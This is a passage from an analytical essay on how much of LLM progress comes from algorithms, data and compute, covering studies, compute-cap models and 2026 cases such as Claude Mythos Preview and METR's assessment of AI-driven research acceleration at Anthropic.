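Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence, and Qwen3 and Llama 2 differ in more than their data. He proposed a cleaner test in which old and new recipes are trained on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran roughly this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

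Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, so data supplied about two-thirds of the gain on a log scale. The two gains overlap, however, so they can't simply be multiplied to get 44×. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

This is good evidence about small models trained on public data, but Patel and Han give reasons why it might not hold for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training data matters a lot, whereas a large model can absorb low-quality text and still learn from the good parts. Many recipe changes are also meant to keep very large training runs stable, which brings no benefit in a small run. They didn't test synthetic or expert-written data, so their experiment leaves out the data that Millidge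 emphasises most.

The role of data also depends on how capability is measured. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter used the 22,000× estimate to argue that data could have contributed at most a factor of about three, because Gundlach and colleagues had explained the rest with other changes. A co-author replied that the paper didn't support this conclusion, because its whole calculation uses loss, which has no simple relationship to performance on tasks. Training on thousands of exam questions can transform a model's exam scores and barely change how well it predicts ordinary web text. The 6× a year from benchmarks therefore includes much more data progress than the 3× a year from loss.

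Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress more finely. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, beyond the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction, have been worth less than about 10× since 2018, or 30% a year. He treats four other sources separately:

- techniques that make long inputs practical, which he can't quantify
- engineering that gets more out of particular hardware
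- better data, including distillation
- changes such as reasoning and image input, which add new abilities and don't fit easily on a scale of efficiency

Engineering is the easiest of these to count twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of peak speed instead of 60% until engineers restore it to 60%. The developer might record a 1.5× efficiency gain, but an outsider who assumes constant utilisation has already counted that gain as compute growth. If analysts had exact FLOP counts, this kind of engineering wouldn't enter the residual. It does enter when they estimate compute from chips or spending and utilisation has risen above its original level.

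Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold fall over seven years could come from cheaper hardware (6×), learning algorithms (5×), engineering (2.5×) and data (8×). On that split, only the 40× from algorithms and data would count as algorithmic progress here, or about 1.7× a year. But Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to the right total, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

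He also says he has no experience training language models. A commenter challenged his low figure for algorithms, listing more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. The commenter estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, is worth about 2× on its own. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques matter but came after the period the paper covers.

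Better data still counts as algorithmic progress, but separating data gains from other gains matters for predicting future progress. Developers can copy a published network design for free, but expert-written data costs money and usually stays private, so a follower may not get that part of the saving. Data gains may also run out sooner. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han used are different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve.

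### Different laboratories, different methods

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues could go wrong by assuming equal methods everywhere. The fit works out two numbers, how much the loss falls each year at fixed compute and how much it falls when compute rises. Algorithmic progress is the first divided by the second:

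log growth rate of algorithmic progress = yearly gain at fixed compute ÷ return to compute

If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes to compute some of the reduction in loss that came from their methods. It then overestimates the return to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. The opposite can happen if a laboratory with better methods needs less compute to lead, as in Whitfill's example of Anthropic beating xAI with a smaller run.

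His evidence for the second case is one comparison. Experiments that varied only the amount of data gave an exponent of about 0.37 for the return to data, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The fit divides by this exponent to get the growth rate, so the true rate could be about a ninth of the estimate.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the two exponents may differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true growth rate was 45% a year, the fit returned 93% when the correlation between a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. Selection can therefore easily produce an error of two or three times in either direction, but a ninefold error would need stronger selection, or larger differences between laboratories, than in those simulations.

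Those differences can be large. In the comments on Byrnes's post, the critic compared three families of openly documented models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. A trend line through the three would show methods getting worse. Byrnes suspects the gap comes from Gopher's training data, which included about 20 times as much text from books.

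*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to deal with the problem by giving each developer its own term, alongside terms for publication date and compute. Compute remained the largest driver of progress. The study leaves out reasoning models and had few figures for large proprietary ones, so it can't show how far apart the leading laboratories are now.

The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids the worst of Whitfill's objection, because differences between laboratories can't bias a slope taken only from Meta's models. They can still bias the trend in b, which follows whichever company holds the capability record. If a more efficient company takes the lead from a less efficient one, b jumps, and an existing difference between the two is counted as a year's improvement. The paper's other two fits, which pool models from many developers,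 have both problems.

Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment that randomly assigns compute or algorithms. Failing that, an analyst would need an event that changed how much compute developers used without affecting their methods, such as an unexpected chip shortage.

### Would better methods arrive without more compute?

The algorithmic share does not by itself predict how much progress would continue if compute were frozen. If methods supplied half the gain, half of progress would continue only if methods would have improved at the same pace without the extra compute, and developers use a great deal of compute to find better methods.

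Whitfill and colleagues put this into a model, which they use to forecast time horizons. They assume that compute for experiments is the only input to research and that new ideas get harder to find. After a period of adjustment, the model gives:

growth rate of algorithms = r × growth rate of experiment compute

Here r is a constant that combines the return to experiments with the difficulty of finding new ideas. The time horizon grows with training compute and with algorithms, and both now depend on compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

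On the usual figures, better methods supply 0.297 of the 0.55 units of capability gained each year. The naive reading assumes that methods would keep improving at this rate even if compute grew more slowly. If a cap halved the growth of compute on the log scale, from 4.5× to about 2.1× a year, capability would then still rise by 0.42 units a year, 23% less than now. In this model it would rise by about 0.28, half as much as now. If compute stopped growing, capability would rise by 0.297 units a year indefinitely on the naive reading, while in the model progress would slow towards zero.

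Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that AI progress would slow perhaps two to three years after compute scaling does, although Whitfill and colleagues expect a faster adjustment. The algorithmic share may therefore predict progress fairly well in the first year after a compute cap but poorly by the fifth.

Whitfill and colleagues used the model to estimate the effect of OpenAI's compute following the company's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend implies. For 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

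The evidence for the model is limited. The steady rise in time horizons within the Llama and Qwen families fits it, but the researchers acknowledge that other models would predict the same rise. Compute and time horizons have both grown steadily, but so have other things that could drive research, such as OpenAI's staff, which has grown about 1.6× a year.

The model's most important assumption is that research labour does not limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues relaxed it by letting staff contribute too, and found that halving compute growth would then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation still assumes staff grow at the human pace of 1.6× a year, so it doesn't cover a company that can run a very large number of AI researchers.

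If AI systems could do the research, labour might grow far faster than compute and keep methods improving after a cap. The paper says that its model rules out such self-sustaining acceleration, and that its forecasts hold only until it begins. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho writes that automated researchers would have to find either methods that scale far better than today's or a great many smaller savings that work at any scale. He thinks both are probably hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already, and he leans towards compute remaining a bottleneck. But he gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

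The compute bottleneck may constrain improvements in training data the least. Patel and Han report an argument by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past data improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different selections of data and keeping the best selection. If better data accounts for most of the residual, more of that progress could continue under a compute cap than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

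Scale dependence makes the bottleneck more likely, because a method that helps only in large runs is hard to recognise in small ones. Small tests also make some methods look better than they are. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

The effect of a compute cap also depends on what it restricts. Whitfill and colleagues model a slowdown in all of a company's research compute, but many proposals limit only the size of the largest training run and would let developers run any number of smaller experiments. Forethought argues that scale dependence makes a limit on run size more effective than people have assumed. In the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as runs grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸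 FLOP. Holding run size fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

By the same reasoning, a policy that let training runs grow but tried to hold back research would work less well than expected. Even a badly built Transformer easily beats an LSTM at today's scale, so somebody would have noticed it eventually. Forethought adds that much larger runs may open up methods that nobody can find now, in which case past rates could overestimate or underestimate future progress.

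## When a model beat the trend in 2026, could outsiders tell why?

When a model scores well above the trend, the subtraction leaves a large residual that an outsider usually has no way to check. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each explained a result that beat their own trends, and METR studied Anthropic's progress using internal data. Comparing these accounts with the public evidence shows how much an outsider could have worked out alone.

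### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to a small group of partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced a new way to check whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's capability index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and called the result the Anthropic ECI (AECI). AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones.

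To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of record-setting Claude models, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The choice of breakpoint matters a lot because the later line covers so little time. The pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. The 67.4 figure annualises the difference between two models, as the misleading comparison of Grok 3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

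Anthropic was cautious about the result. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so its score had wide error bars, and another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed it. The company uses the ratio mainly to rule out a speedup caused by AI. If overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up, but if it has, the cause still has to be found.

False alarms are also common with this kind of test. Anthropic modelled its method on the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho's team had tried on simulated data. When the simulated pace doubled, the method flagged the change within two to three months, but it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If an analyst starts with a 20% probability of a real doubling, and the test catches every real one, a flag raises that probability to only about 40%.

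The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, gives a simpler comparison. A line through eight earlier Claude models, ending with Opus 4.6, rises 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above that line, which is within the normal error. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

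### Human research or a bigger training run?

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal research secrets. It gave external reviewers more information.

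The system card also argues that Mythos Preview was not yet speeding up progress much. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Ryan Greenblatt, using his own model of AI research, estimated that a fourfold increase in productivity would speed up progress by about 1.75×. When Anthropic followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind.

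This explanation distinguishes human research from AI research, but outsiders also want to know how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from a larger training run. These can be hard to separate if the research advance was a way to train a much larger model successfully. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series.

By a rough calculation, raising a model 5.8 points above the old trend through compute alone would take about 3.6× as much compute as the trend's normal growth already provides. This is exp(5.8 / 4.5), using the slope of 4.5 points per unit of log compute measured on Epoch AI's current index. With a slope of 2.9, roughly the original Llama 3.1 figure in the same units, the multiple is about 7.4×. Both slopes come from another scale and from much smaller models, so these numbers show only what is plausible.

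Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's overall compute supply that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. If Opus 4.6 was among the 2026 models that Sam McCandlish put below 10²⁶, Mythos used more than ten times as much compute as Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. Compute normally grows about 1.3× in two months, so Mythos would have used at least 7.8 times as much as normal growth predicts, enough to explain the whole jump without any improvement in methods.

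If Mythos instead took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Opus 4.6 took 10²⁶, the extra compute is only about 1.6×, which accounts for about 2 of the 5.8 points at the higher slope. Both scenarios fit what Anthropic has made public, so an outsider could have concluded that better methods produced most of the jump or none of it.

The result for Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that scale caused Mythos's jump. If the advances behind Mythos had helped models of every size, Opus 4.7 should have risen above the trend too. But its training may have been too far along to benefit. The advances may also have helped much more in a large training run than in a small one, like the scale-dependent methods that Gundlach and colleagues studied. In that case, the jump can't be cleanly attributed to compute or to methods, because it required both.

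### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind gave a different explanation for its own above-trend model, Gemini 4 Argon. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company credited the model's high score to more compute and organisational investment, and that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

If that is right, an outsider who assumed normal compute growth would have overestimated algorithmic progress. Knowing the explanation helps only a little unless the analyst also knows how much compute Google added. "Organisational investment" is even harder to classify. Larger or better coordinated teams can improve a model by finding better methods, which counts as algorithmic progress here, unlike extra training compute. Without knowing how much each cause contributed, an outsider can't tell whether the residual should be large or small.

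In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported by The News International that AI helping to develop its successors was a major factor in recent gains. This and the October account could both be true, though they seem to conflict. AI might do a lot of useful research without speeding up progress if its help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant the speed of releases rather than the growth in capability. Neither statement included numbers that would let an outsider tell which explanation is right.

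### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's study is the best check available because an outside organisation saw figures that developers normally keep secret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let the team use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

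According to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from the assessment, METR saw:

- measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the training compute used for each
- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts of how a future model would perform

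METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3× or 3×. The public part of the evidence is the AECI trend. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that progress on this trend since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

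With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4×. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9× overstates the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4× misleading. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

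METR offered a fuller explanation of the change than an outsider could. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, which is a little under two-fifths of current progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly interpret METR's estimates to mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

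Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The terms of METR's access let it disclose that Anthropic had removed something, but not what. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the unredacted version.

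Full access didn't remove the uncertainty either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

### Was it AI or research compute?

The strongest challenge to the 80% concerns compute for experiments rather than for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model from Greenblatt:

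software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies research labour tenfold and the company also expands its research compute tenfold. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI a share of about 44%. Tadepalli also puts the AI share below half, and says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

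The argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, so confirming it would require data on the company's actual research compute. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made researchers more productive, someone could also reasonably credit AI with all of the gain. But Tadepalli's division is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what would happen if a rule limited research compute.

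Subtracting the effect of training compute can't distinguish between gains from more experiments and gains from AI researchers, because both end up in the residual.

### What an outsider could have calculated

The next table assumes that training compute kept growing 4.5× a year, which is consistent with METR's finding on compute. It starts from the old AECI trend of 13.6 points a year, uses the slope of 4.5 points from Epoch AI's scale, and applies the speed-ups METR obtained.

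| Pace relative to the old trend | AECI points a year | Yearly algorithmic progress | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 13.6 | 4.6× | 50% |
| 1.1× (lowest METR variant) | 15.0 | 6.2× | 55% |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 19.0 | 15× | 64% |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 25.8 | 69× | 74% |
| 2.9× (highest METR variant) | 39.4 | about 1,400× | 83% |

Exponentiating a short, steep trend has again given an implausible multiplier of 1,400×. Even the main estimate raises the share only from a half to three-quarters.

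The calculation gives outsiders some reason to doubt that compute alone caused the acceleration. At this slope, with no change in algorithmic progress, training compute would have had to grow about 68× in a year, instead of 4.5×, to produce the 1.9× pace. Anthropic's spending suggests that its total computing power grew about 6× a year, so the share going to one training run would have had to rise more than tenfold. But if current methods gain twice as much from extra compute as Llama did, growth of about 18× would be enough, and the share would only have to triple, which is much easier to imagine.

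Cotra applies the same relationship in reverse. If software improvements alone doubled the overall pace, they must have sped up by more than 2×, because training compute also contributes to the pace and didn't speed up. She estimates that software improvements sped up by 2.5× to 3×. Experiments need compute as well as labour, so research labour must have increased even more, and she estimates about 10× today. Anthropic staff informally report about 12×.

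In April, Anthropic had thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity increase of around 40×. So even an outsider who knew exactly how productive AI had made Anthropic's researchers would have faced a fourfold disagreement over the increase needed.

The public record contained signs of a speed-up. The best scores on Epoch AI's index recently rose about 1.4 times as fast as before, at 19 points a year instead of 14. METR's figure for all developers was also 1.4 times, though the two figures cover different periods and the match may be a coincidence.

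The timing of Anthropic's gains was harder to see. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at its public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7× in one of Anthropic's system cards to 1.9× and made that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders see those models only after release, if at all.

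Well-informed forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for 2026. Even the most aggressive forecast that Lifland and colleagues published, less than three months before the assessment, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. All of them have since moved their forecasts forward, and METR's report was the biggest single reason. METR's estimate could still be too high, but these forecasters evidently learned something from it that they had not learned from public data.

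### What Anthropic's risk reports told the public

Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover how much AI is speeding up its research. Outsiders might hope to use these reports in place of internal data. METR reviewed two of them in 2026.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

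The February report also gave readers little to test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the gain below a factor of 2. The private version added the company's central estimate, which was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an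 acceleration of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly affect an estimate of algorithmic progress, but a factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's criterion for "dramatic acceleration" is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

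METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might imminently cross the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Cotra reads the November assessment the same way. Someone with only the public August report would have known that the speed-up was below 2×, but not that Anthropic's central estimate was so close to 2×.
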